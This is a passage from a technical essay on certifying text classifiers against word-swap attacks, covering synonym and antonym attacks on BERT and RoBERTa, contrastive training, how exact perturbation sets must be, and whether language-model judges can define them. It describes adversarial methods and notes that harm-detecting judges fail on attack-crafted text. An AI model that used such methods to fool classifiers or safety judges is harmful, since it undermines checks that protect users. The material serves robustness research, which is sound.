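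The synonym attack looks for sensitivity errors by searching for swaps from the same kind of list that change the model's answer. The antonym attack looks for invariance errors by replacing a single word with its opposite from WordNet, and it succeeds if the model's answer stays the same.

For their antonym attack, Chen and colleagues chose tasks in which replacing a word with its antonym should usually change the correct label. The main one was MNLI, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They left the open cases out of this attack because an antonym may not change their label. In one example, the second sentence says that employers have continued to drive. The attack changed "employers" to "employee", and BERT still predicted, with 99.5% confidence, that the first sentence entailed the second.

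The table gives the success rates of both attacks on MNLI. The last two rows show a remedy that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| Random synonym swaps (Ye and colleagues) | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial training (Yoo and Qi) | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
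| Contrastive, separate pairs | 26.7% | 35.5% | 27.3% | 38.7% |
| Contrastive, triplets | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Training on random synonym swaps lowered the synonym attack's success rate by 26 percentage points for BERT and 21 for RoBERTa, but it raised the antonym attack's success rate by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Accuracy on unaltered sentence pairs fell by less than two points, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem.

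The direction was the same on three other data sets. On pairs of questions that may be duplicates, the antonym attack's success rate rose from 44.9% to 50.1% for BERT and from 40.5% to 46.1% for RoBERTa. With BERT, it rose from 67.8% to 77.2% on a smaller set of paraphrases, and from 69.9% to 72.1% on another entailment set. Smaller training batches made the model ignore more synonyms and more antonyms.

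Other parts of the evidence are weaker. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation, as in "I can do it" and "I can't do it", they found the trade-off for duplicate questions but no significant one on MNLI. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from edits built to fool it, did not consistently raise the success rate of antonym edits. On duplicate questions, it lowered BERT's rate from 44.9% to 36.3%. The side effect may therefore depend on Ye and colleagues' method, which trains on random swaps without checking whether they fool the model.

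Chen and colleagues also report no human check that the antonyms changed the correct label. Where the label stayed the same, a model that kept its answer was right, but the attack still counted as a success. This inflates all the antonym rates. It could also account for part of the rise, since a model that has learned to ignore harmless edits should keep its answer more often in these cases.

No certificate failed in these experiments. The antonyms need not be in the set that the method certifies, and most of them probably aren't, since Chiang and Lee found essentially no antonyms among the 30 nearest neighbours in vectors adjusted like those of Ye and colleagues. The digit experiments showed forced errors inside the certified ball, whereas Chen and colleagues show that the invariance a model learns from synonyms can spread to edits outside the set. Even a perfect list of synonyms might therefore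 not prevent this side effect. A review, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), describes similar side effects of robust training in general, including a reduced ability to make fine distinctions and sometimes greater vulnerability to other attacks.

### Teaching a model which edits matter

The remedy in the last two rows of the table is contrastive training. It uses both kinds of edit. For each text x, a program makes one version with synonyms, x<sub>s</sub>, and one with an antonym, x<sub>a</sub>. The distance d, from 0 to 1, compares the model's internal vectors for two texts. Alongside the usual training for correct labels, the triplet version adds a penalty:

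> max(0, d(x, x<sub>s</sub>) + m − d(x, x<sub>a</sub>)).

The margin m sets how much farther from the original the antonym version should be than the synonym version. Chen and colleagues got the best results with m = 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3, the penalty is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Training lowers the penalty by moving the synonym version closer and the antonym version farther away. This brings the model's internal distance closer to an aligned one, at least for these two kinds of edit.

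On MNLI, the success rate of the antonym attack fell to between 33% and 39%, but the synonym attack still succeeded in 26% to 28% of cases, compared with about 10% after training on synonyms alone. RoBERTa lost almost all of its protection against synonyms. The training and test antonyms also came from the same source, so the result does not show that the model would detect other changes in meaning. Someone also still has to supply two lists, one of edits to ignore and one of edits to treat as changes in meaning.

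*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses a large language model to write training examples that cover many forms of negation and hedging. Contrastive training on these examples greatly improved sentence embeddings on tests of negation. A large language model trained on the same examples understood negation better but became slightly worse at mathematics. The study examines how well models recognise changes of meaning and doesn't test a certificate.

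### One-word changes and recent language models

The models in Chen and colleagues' experiments are small by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the training experiment on recent ones. The closest study, Ismailov and Asanova's *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), tests models that are already trained. They took 50 programming exercises from the practice site LeetCode and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to change exactly one word in each so that the old solution would no longer pass. A typical change turns "max" into "min". They repeated this up to ten times per exercise, each change building on the last.

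Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then solved the altered exercises, and Ismailov and Asanova ran the resulting code on the tests for the original exercise. Code that passes these tests suggests that the model solved the original problem instead of the altered one. Only 54% of the answers failed the original tests when the exercise kept its descriptive function name, compared with 66% when a neutral name replaced it. The descriptive name evidently made the models more likely to solve the familiar exercise. Variants trained to reason at length were no better at detecting the change.

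The old tests are a crude measure of invariance errors. Some one-word changes may leave the old solution correct, and code can fail the old tests because it solves neither version of the exercise. The models already failed about 8% to 15% of the unaltered exercises. Ismailov and Asanova did not train any model for robustness, so their results cannot show that such training causes the errors, only that models far more capable than BERT could still fail to respond to a single word that changes the task.

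## Does the perturbation set have to be exact?

Premise 2 requires S(x) to equal M(x), the set of all meaning-preserving edits, and existing sets don't. In practice, a user wants the certificate to cover every paraphrase without forcing the classifier into an error. A set can meet both demands without equaling M(x), and a set that meets only one may still be useful.

### Sets that leave paraphrases out

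If every text in S(x) means the same as x but some paraphrases are missing, S(x) is an inner approximation of M(x). For "The plot is good.", S(x) might contain only "The plot's good." and "The storyline is good." A certificate over this set is true, and for sentiment it never requires the classifier to give a wrong label, but the classifier may still mislabel "Good plot.", which the set omits.

If a perturbation set contains only paraphrases, the failures a tester finds in it give a lower bound on failures over M(x). Huang and colleagues tried every permitted synonym swap on film-review sentences, and the classifier labelled 69.8% of the sentences correctly throughout. If all those swaps preserved meaning, the classifier gets at least 30.2% of the sentences wrong in some wording, including 15.2% that it gets wrong in the original wording.

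Certified accuracy over an inner approximation S(x) doesn't bound accuracy over M(x) in either direction. If certified accuracy is 80%, accuracy over M(x) could be higher, because the verifier may have failed to certify some texts on which the classifier is robust. It could also be lower, because a certified text may have a paraphrase outside S(x) that the classifier mislabels.

The certificate does let an engineer rule out specific faults. If the classifier has one certificate for typing errors in a review and another for synonyms, neither kind of edit alone can have caused a changed label. Together, the two certificates cover the union of their sets, but not a version with both a typing error and a synonym, which belongs to neither set.

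One objection is that users will take "certified robust" to cover all rewordings. A more precise description, such as "no swap from this word list changes the label", would help, but only if people read it. An objection that is harder to answer is that training for a certificate can make a model ignore changes that matter, as Chen and colleagues found with antonyms, and these changes can lie outside the certified set. Users therefore need to know how the model performs on edits that should change its answer, which a certificate over an inner approximation cannot show.

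### A certificate over two finite lists

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* gives a certificate that partly addresses both objections. It applies to document search, where an embedding turns the query and each document into a vector of length 1, and the program retrieves documents whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. For each query x, the certificate relies on two finite lists from the user, one of edits that preserve the meaning of x and one of edits that change it.

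The certificate records R, the largest distance between the vector of x and that of any text on the meaning-preserving list. Moving the query's vector by R changes its similarity to any document by at most R, so if a document clears the threshold by more than R, every listed paraphrase retrieves it too. Suppose R is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 and a document has a similarity of 0.75. It clears the threshold by 0.25, so the guarantee holds.

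If an auditor then adds a paraphrase at distance 0.3, R rises to 0.3 and the guarantee for this document lapses. Adding paraphrases can never lower R, because R is the maximum distance over the list. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* presents this as a safeguard, since nobody can make the guarantee look stronger by adding paraphrases. But leaving paraphrases out can have that effect. With an empty list, R would be 0, so R is meaningful only together with the list.

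The second list is there to catch excessive invariance. An embedding that gives every text the same vector would have R = 0 but be useless. The certificate therefore includes r, the smallest distance from x to any text on the meaning-changing list, and a separate test checks whether r is greater than R. If it is, a ball around x contains all the listed paraphrases and none of the listed changes, which an aligned distance would guarantee for all texts.

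In a trial with 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each, and a panel of three language models checked them. Only 30% of the questions passed the test with a commercial embedding, and 20% with an open one. On 64 longer paragraphs, the figures were 100% and 98%. Negating a short question may change one word while a paraphrase rewords the whole sentence, so the negation is often closer to the original. With the commercial embedding, 97% of the short questions passed when the edits were only trivial surface changes and swapped names, but 45% passed when they were full paraphrases and changed attributes such as dates.

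The trial used one benchmark, and language models both wrote and judged the edits. The paper assumes without proof that the paraphrases are faithful, so a wrong entry on the list makes the set too broad but doesn't invalidate the proof. Since the lists are finite, a user could also run the search on every entry, but the bound holds for any document, including those added later.

### Sets that contain every paraphrase

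An outer approximation contains all of M(x) and some other texts. If the classifier's answer is constant over this set, it is constant over every paraphrase, including those that nobody has thought of. As with the digits, the extra texts do harm only where their correct label differs from that of x. At the extreme, if S(x) contains every possible text, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be certified.

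Changing "Emma Stone is superb." to "Emily Blunt is superb." changes who is praised, and so the meaning, but both sentences are positive. A certificate that covers every actor's name is too broad by the standard of premise 2, but the extra breadth is useful. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested three commercial sentiment services and two research models on tweets about airlines. Switching people's names, which should not affect the sentiment, caused failures in 2.4% to 15.1% of tests, and switching places caused failures in 6.4% to 20.8%. If the perturbation set were restricted to M(x), the certificate would not cover these faults.

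Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, found the same weakness in a classifier that detects toxic comments. They replaced "he" or "she" in online comments with the names of controversial public figures. Depending on the score at which a comment counted as toxic, roughly 10% to 40% of the toxic labels could flip. They also point out that "He is like Gandhi" and "he is like Hitler" differ only in a name but should get very different sentiment scores. A classifier certified to give the same result for all names would get one of these sentences wrong.

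For some perturbation sets, no proof is needed that the classifier's output stays constant. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. One of their remedies, "blindness", replaces every listed term for a social group with the same placeholder before classification. Swapping one listed term for another then cannot change the output, because the classifier receives the same input both times.

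Blindness also removes differences that matter. The classifier can no longer distinguish "That's so gay," which is often an insult, from "That's so straight," which is not. Garg and colleagues found no significant loss of overall accuracy, which suggests such cases were rare in their test data. But rare cases still matter to the people the insults target, and an attacker could choose exactly these cases.

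### Sets between M(x) and L(x)

For tasks where M(x) lies inside L(x), the set of label-preserving edits, a set can avoid both faults if it satisfies

> M(x) ⊆ S(x) ⊆ L(x),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The left half says that S(x) includes every paraphrase. The right half says that it includes no edit that changes the correct label. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly and has a certificate over S(x). For any x′ in S(x),

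> f(x′) = f(x) = O(x) = O(x′).

The first equality follows from the certificate, the second from the correct classification of x, and the third from S(x) ⊆ L(x). The classifier is therefore right about every text in the set, including every paraphrase of x. Premise 2 requires more than this, so it is too strong for these tasks. This argument is our own, and we know of no source that states the condition for text.

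For the film review, S(x) could contain every paraphrase of "Emma Stone is superb." with any actor's name in place of hers. This set is much larger than M(x), but it forces no error. It is much smaller than L(x), which contains every positive review ever written.

Each half appears separately in research on other kinds of data. Wong and Kolter treat their learned set of images as a stand-in for a true set that nobody can write down, and require it to contain a close match for each real alteration, which corresponds to the left half. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a version of the right half, in which a classifier must keep its answer around x only as far as the best possible classifier would. The allowed radius therefore varies from one input to the next. Nobody can compute this radius directly from data because it depends on the ideal classifier, so the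 paper proposes a substitute.

Earlier work had concluded that no classifier could be both robust and highly accurate. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) attribute this conclusion to an inexact definition of an adversarial change. They prove that some classifiers are both robust and highly accurate under a corrected definition, which supports the claim that a better perturbation set removes the accuracy loss. The proof doesn't establish that such a classifier can be trained.

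The right half doesn't have to hold for every text either. Suppose 85% of reviews are correctly labelled and certified, and for 5% of all reviews S(x) contains at least one edit that changes the label. Even if all of that 5% are among the certified reviews, the classifier is right about every edit in S(x) for at least 80% of reviews. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) gives a related link between robustness and accuracy for edits drawn at random, and calls it "trivial but noteworthy". The worst-case version is just as simple, but it requires an estimate of the 5%. A review counts towards the 5% if even one text in a possibly enormous set has a different label, so checking a random sample of edits may greatly underestimate it.

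### How much room the task leaves

The distance between M(x) and L(x) depends on how much of the meaning the task uses. Each edit in this table changes the meaning:

| Task | Edit | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | "The team won the final." → "The team lost the final." | Sport in both cases |
| Sentiment | "Emma Stone is superb." → "Emily Blunt is superb." | Positive in both cases |
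| Entailment: does the text imply "A woman is outdoors."? | "A woman plays the violin in the park." → "A woman plays the guitar in the park." | Yes in both cases |
| Translation into French | "I saw a red car." → "I saw a blue car." | Changes |
| Open-ended reply | "Suggest a present for my sister, who likes gardening." → "Suggest a present for my sister, who likes climbing." | A good reply changes |

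For topic classification, even reversing the result of the match is harmless. Fewer edits are safe for sentiment, because a reversal often changes the label. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attack programs against classifiers and asked people to label a sample of the successful attacks. People still gave the original label to about 81% of the altered texts in abuse detection, but only 48% to 52% in sentiment analysis. One program had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". Successful attacks aren't typical edits, so the comparison is rough, but the difference fits the idea that some tasks allow more edits than others.

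In entailment, whether an edit to the first sentence is harmless depends on the second sentence. If the second sentence is "A woman is playing the violin," replacing the violin in the first changes the answer, but moving the woman from the park to a kitchen doesn't. So no fixed list of harmless swaps can work for every pair of sentences.

Duplicate-question detection leaves even less room for an inexact perturbation set when the two questions are duplicates. If both ask what India thinks of Donald Trump, replacing his name in both leaves them duplicates, but replacing it in only one does not. Ribeiro and colleagues tested both kinds of edit and found that BERT and RoBERTa wrongly changed their answer in 11.8% and 9.4% of tests when the name changed in both questions. When it changed in only one, they still labelled the questions duplicates in 35.1% and 30.1% of tests. To satisfy a certificate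 that covers name swaps in a single question, a model would have to make this second kind of error.

For translation, L(x) is almost the same as M(x), since a translation should carry over nearly all of the meaning. The two can differ where the target language drops a distinction. For example, "I saw his car." and "I saw her car." mean different things, but "J'ai vu sa voiture." is a correct translation of both.

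The certificate's formula is also harder to apply to translation, because a sentence has many correct translations. Requiring f(x′) = f(x) word for word would count harmless variation as failure. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, instead expect source sentences with equivalent meaning to have translations with equivalent meaning. They score an attack as the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1: how similar the altered source is to the original, and the proportion of translation quality lost. A total above 1 means that the attack damaged the translation more than the source. For one older French-to-English system, scrambling letters within a word scored 1.10, but replacing a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours scored only 0.93, so by this measure the replacements changed the source more than they harmed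 the translation.

These scores came from an automatic measure that counts shared character strings, a crude guide to meaning. A certificate for translation would need a reliable measure of meaning for both the source and the output.

Open-ended replies make this even harder. Some edits change a request's meaning but leave the same reply acceptable, since a gardening book may suit an aunt as well as a sister. But nobody can list all the good replies to a request. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* describes robustness as less well defined for generated text than for fixed labels, partly for lack of reliable ways to compare two open-ended texts. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* excludes creative writing and open-ended generation from its intended uses.

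### Recognising paraphrases and rejecting label changes

Where there is room, a judge has an easier task than premise 3 supposes. Consider a judge that decides which edits of "The plot is good." to admit to S(x) for a sentiment classifier:

| Edited text | What the judge must do |
|---|---|
| The plot is a good one. | Accept |
| The acting is good. | Either |
| The plot holds water. | Either |
| The plot is good for a nap. | Reject |

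An exact meaning judge has to reject both middle rows, and an exact label judge has to accept them if they count as positive. In that case, a set between M(x) and L(x) can include or exclude either row. An exact judge of either kind would produce a valid set, so defining one is no harder than judging meaning exactly or judging labels exactly, whichever is easier, and it may be easier than both.

The first and last rows remain difficult because the judge must still recognise every paraphrase and reject every label change. A judge that rejects uncertain cases will leave out paraphrases, and one that accepts them will let in label changes. The freedom in the middle helps only if the uncertain cases lie there.

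Some researchers have tried to enforce label preservation directly. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) uses language models conditioned on each class, such as positive and negative reviews. Its attack accepts a new phrase only if the phrase is sufficiently more likely under the original class than under the others. Human raters found that it preserved labels better than the methods it was compared with. But comparing a phrase's likelihood under each class is a standard way to classify text, so the filter is another sentiment classifier with its own errors.

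In one version of their training method, Garg and colleagues required similar outputs before and after a swap of group terms only for comments that people had labelled non-toxic. They reasoned that such a swap rarely changes the correct label of a harmless comment, whereas an insult may depend on the group it names. This simpler rule doesn't require judging each edit, but it does require the correct label of the original comment. That label is available during training but not when the classifier assesses a new comment.

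### When the wording decides the label

The condition M(x) ⊆ S(x) ⊆ L(x) has no solution if M(x) contains an edit outside L(x). This happens in Morris and colleagues' task of dating English passages, where replacing "why" with its paraphrase "wherefore" can change the label. Any set that contains every paraphrase then forces an error, as does the set premise 2 calls for. If S(x) = M(x), a certificate for a modern passage containing "why" would prove that the classifier also labels the "wherefore" version Modern.

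This is because meaning was only a substitute for the label. Morris and colleagues explain that many attack programs try to preserve meaning in order to keep the correct output the same. This works when the label depends on what a text means, but not when it depends on how the text is worded. Other tasks where wording matters include identifying an anonymous author, grading a pupil's grammar and recognising a dialect. For these, the user should give up the left half of the condition and keep S(x) inside L(x), even though this leaves out many paraphrases.

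A general-purpose chat model receives some requests whose answers depend only on meaning and others whose answers also depend on wording. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" have the same answer. "How many words does this question contain?" and "What is the number of words in this question?" mean nearly the same, but the correct answers are seven and nine. No single rule about meaning gives the right perturbation set for both pairs, so somebody has to work out what a request asks for before deciding which rewordings should leave the answer unchanged.

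## Can the judge be weaker than the model, or stronger?

According to Premise 3, only a judge as capable as the model can decide exactly which edits preserve meaning. But a weaker judge might be enough if comparing two texts is easier than labelling one. A user could also get around the premise by certifying a small classifier with help from a stronger judge, such as a large language model or a panel of people.

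### Comparing two texts and labelling one

A classifier gets only the edited text. A judge also gets the original and its label, and can often ignore the words the two texts share. Suppose somebody changes "film" to "movie" in a 200-word review. The classifier has to work out the reviewer's opinion from the whole review, while the judge mostly needs to know that "film" and "movie" mean the same thing.

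Some measurements support this argument. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared two versions of the language model Qwen3 as judges of whether differently worded answers are equivalent. One has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other 235 billion, but their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average. Where they disagreed, the smaller judge was usually stricter and rejected less obvious rewordings. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had judges with 7 and 72 billion parameters score how far sets of five answers agreed in meaning. Both judges' scores correlated with those of two human experts at about 0.80, although the automatic score matched the human one exactly in only 66% of cases. Judges simpler than these do worse. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026)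 first detected paraphrases with a small entailment classifier, which was right on 85% of 400 hand-labelled items, then switched to GPT-4, which was right on 98%.

These pairs came from ordinary use, and an attacker can choose harder ones. A review might say, "My brother called this film a masterpiece. He is usually right." Changing "right" to "wrong" reverses the verdict on the film, even though the edited word describes the brother. If the first sentence were "My brother said it would rain," the same edit would not change the verdict. The judge has to work out what the brother is right about and whether the verdict depends on it, which is much of what the classifier has to do.

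The other example is a missing comma, from the American court case O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy (2017), which Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) cite in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. Maine's overtime law exempted several kinds of work with food, in a list ending with "packing for shipment or distribution". Without a comma after "shipment", the phrase could be read as exempting only packing. With one, distribution would clearly be a separate exemption, and delivery drivers would lose their overtime pay. The dispute ended in a settlement worth millions of dollars. In most other sentences, a comma there would not change the meaning.

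Even adding a negative word doesn't always have the same effect. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a language model checked automatically negated questions and rejected 16.9% because the added word changed only part of the question instead of negating all of it. The added word was "never" in 84% of the rejected questions. Three people then checked 240 questions for the same fault, and all three agreed on 77% of them.

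*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also shows that a task that sounds easier than classification can be nearly as hard. It studies detectors, which are classifiers that may reject an input instead of labeling it. A detector is robust up to distance ε if it labels the original input correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

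The construction works for any true distance, including the number of replaced words. Suppose a detector is robust to two replacements in a text x, and an attacker replaces one word.

1. The new classifier runs the detector on the altered text. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the detector rejects the text, the classifier searches all texts one replacement away for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because x is among them.
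3. Any text it finds is at most two replacements from x, so the detector's label for that text is correct.

The theorem doesn't limit how long the search can take. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, replacing one word in a four-word review can produce about 200,000 texts. For a 200-word review and a detector that withstands ten replacements, the search would cover about 10<sup>33</sup> texts. The resulting classifier would be too slow to use, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims about detectors are plausible. The developers of one detector for photographs claimed 75% accuracy under changes of l2 size 2.9. This implied that a slow classifier could reach 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The main reason was that most developers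 had tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks rather than attacks aimed at the detector.

This gives premise 3 only limited support. A detector gets only the altered text, whereas the judge of an edit also has the original. The proof also needs a ball defined by a true distance, which M(x) is not. Tramèr adds that the reduction is less meaningful for certified classifiers, because given enough time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by trying every input in the ball.

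A judge that does well on a fixed collection of edits may still fail on edits chosen to fool it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that models that judge whether a text is harmful agree closely with people on standard test sets, but often do little better than chance on text produced under attack.

### Using a stronger judge in advance

A capable judge can be slow or expensive as long as it is used only to build the perturbation set. A large model or a panel of people reviews the proposed edits and produces a list, and the verifier then uses only that list. For a small classifier, this answers both premises 3 and 4. A BERT-sized network could be certified robust to edits approved by a model hundreds of times larger.

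The catalogue *perturber* gives an example of such a check, in which Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model, judged 313 pairs of texts three times each. It rated the meaning as the same in every pair where the edit changed only layout, conventions such as quotation style, or the spaces and marks around the text. It gave that rating 74% of the time for word-level changes such as typos and synonyms, and 15% of the time on average for edits that deliberately changed the content.

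The paper on *perturber* also measures how much of the text each edit changes, because a judge might be "rubber-stamping near-identical text". Even so, in one of its examples the verdict is "same" for an edit that turns "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". The paper says these checks characterise the edits' fidelity but don't guarantee it.

Human judges are limited by time. Tramèr and colleagues tested every classifier on the same altered digits because they considered human labels expensive. With text, the number of variants makes this problem much worse. If ten words in a sentence each have four options, including the original, there are only 30 substitutes, which a panel could check in a morning. But they combine into 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 sentences, and at ten seconds each, one person would need about 2,900 hours to read them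 all. A panel that checks only the list of substitutes doesn't see how the swaps combine. And if there are few enough sentences for a panel to read them all, the classifier can be run on all of them too, which makes a proof unnecessary.

Researchers certify a classifier on test reviews they already have, but a classifier in use receives new ones. Either the judge examines the possible edits of each new review, and so no longer works in advance, or it supplies a general table of synonyms in advance, which brings back the problem of words with several senses.

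No stronger model can act as judge for the most capable language model. People can still judge everyday sentences, but they may miss a changed condition in a long proof or program that the model follows better than they do. A second copy of the model could judge instead, and it is as capable as premise 3 requires, but it is likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model overlooks that "He is usually wrong" reverses the review. It then approves the edit as judge and keeps its answer as classifier, so the verifier can certify the error.

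Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, raise a similar problem for filters that block harmful prompts. If a filter is as powerful as the model it guards, somebody has to make sure the filter behaves as intended. Their main theorem concerns weaker filters. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that some language models have no efficient separate filter that reliably tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof constructs a special model, which they concede may behave in a contrived way, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have this property. The theorem also doesn't address whether two texts are paraphrases, so it supports premise 3 only by analogy.

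Small changes to the input might fool a neural judge of meaning, as they fooled DreamSim, a learned image distance. Certifying the judge would require a perturbation set for pairs of texts, and another judge to define that set. In practice, this regress ends with people, because the labelling oracle stands for human agreement, but people can check only a sample of what the neural judge approved.

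### How many errors a judge can afford

Suppose that half of the 1,048,576 sentences, or 524,288, change the meaning of the original. A judge that wrongly accepts 0.1% of these lets in about 524, and an attacker needs just one. If one in ten of the 524 also changes the label, the set forces about 52 errors. To let in fewer than one on average, the judge would have to wrongly accept fewer than one in 524,288 of the sentences it should reject. For a sentence with 20 such words instead of ten, a 0.1% error rate would let in about 550 million changes of meaning.

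A sampled audit can't establish such a low rate. Suppose an auditor draws 300 accepted sentences at random and people find nothing wrong with them. If the share of bad sentences is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the accepted sentences are bad, which still allows more than 5,000 bad sentences in a set of roughly 525,000. With the 524 bad sentences from the example, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time. If the set contained only one bad sentence, the auditor would have to check 95% of the set to have a 95% chance of finding it.

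Statisticians can also correct for a judge's known errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's rates of right and wrong acceptance to adjust its estimates. In a simple version of this idea, a judge accepts 95% of good edits and 5% of bad ones. If it accepts 77% of all edits, the true share of good ones is (0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 80%. This corrects the average but doesn't identify the bad edits. The average is enough for measuring how a classifier copes with typical rewordings, where one error in a thousand is very good, but not for a certificate.

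### Language models as judges of meaning

Recent language models can match a single person at judging ordinary edits. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two language models to check whether edits changed one attribute of a text and left another alone. Klein tested these judges on restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service, and that five other workers had labelled. The judges had to decide whether each opinion was the same before and after the edit. On 529 pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority 92% of the time, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the other four 90% to 91% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-32B agreed with the human majority only 77% to 84% of the time, mostly because it reported changes that the workers had not seen.

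Klein accepted an edit only if both judges approved it. This rule rejected 84% of the edits that failed to change the intended opinion, but also half of the edits that succeeded. About 6% of the accepted edits were still wrong by the human labels. A perturbation set built this way would therefore leave out many valid edits and still include some invalid ones.

Klein then tested the judges on deliberate errors, starting with edited product reviews that both judges had accepted. Each edit added or removed a negation but was meant to preserve the opinion. Klein added one further error to each review and had the judges check it again. The table shows how often they still accepted the edit, with 50 edits in each row.

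| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-120b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The last row is high partly because Klein's rule tolerates minor changes of meaning. The reversals are more serious. Both judges accepted 6% of them, but would have accepted about 1% (0.08 × 0.14) if their errors were independent. In a second set of 50, both accepted 8%, compared with about 2% expected under independence. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only three and four edits, but they suggest that models on a panel share many of their mistakes. Klein notes that most of the accepted reversals changed one aspect of a mixed review and not the overall verdict, so the rate of missed label changes is probably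 lower. If a judge's error rate were 6%, it would wrongly accept about 31,000 of the meaning-changing sentences in the ten-word example.

Judges can also disagree about the label itself. Klein replaced references to Muslims or LGBTQ people in online comments with references to Christians or straight people. Qwen3-32B judged that 45% of 762 swaps left the comment's toxicity unchanged, while gpt-oss-120b judged that almost all of them did. A perturbation set for a toxicity classifier would therefore depend heavily on which model its builder used as the judge.

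Several other studies report high agreement or low rejection rates. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people compared 1,072 pairs of questions and agreed with an automatic equivalence check on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the data set. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), two models judged the same 250 paraphrases of collections of tweets. GPT-4.1 rejected 2.4% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 8.0%, more than three times as many.

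A judge's high agreement with humans can be misleading when most pairs are fine. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studied pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable English than the other. Human judges found 5.5% of the pairs faulty, but a panel of language models flagged only 1.7%. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the humans on 94.5% of the pairs. The task concerns acceptability, not meaning, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge that sees mostly good edits.

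Judges that give a similarity score instead of a yes or no have a further weakness, because the shared text that makes comparison easier also raises the score. Aksoy and colleagues had seven language models score, from 0 to 100, how similar Wikipedia passages were to copies with one sentence changed. When a single-sentence passage was negated, average scores ranged from 18 for GPT-4o to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, a cut-off of 90 would therefore accept nearly all of these negations.

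These scores may reflect GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions, which were to rate overall similarity and give credit for shared topics, rather than a failure to detect the word "not". When Aksoy and colleagues varied the instructions for another model, Gemma 4, the average score for negated passages ranged from 64 to 91. To make the judgment more objective, they also had Gemma list the claims in each passage as triples of subject, relation and object, and used a program to calculate how many triples the two passages had in common. But Gemma often produced different triples for the same text, so pairs of identical passages averaged only 58. A pair with a changed sentence outscored an identical pair of the same length in 37% to 41% of comparisons.

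Some of a judge's errors are harmless for the task. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used a language model with 4 billion parameters to filter paraphrases, and trained a safety classifier to score the paraphrases alike. One pair listed in the paper is "I cannot assist with that." and "Let's move on to another topic." These don't mean the same thing, but both are safe replies, so the classifier can score them alike without error. A rather loose judge of meaning can therefore still supply useful training data for this classifier.

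### Texts that contain programs

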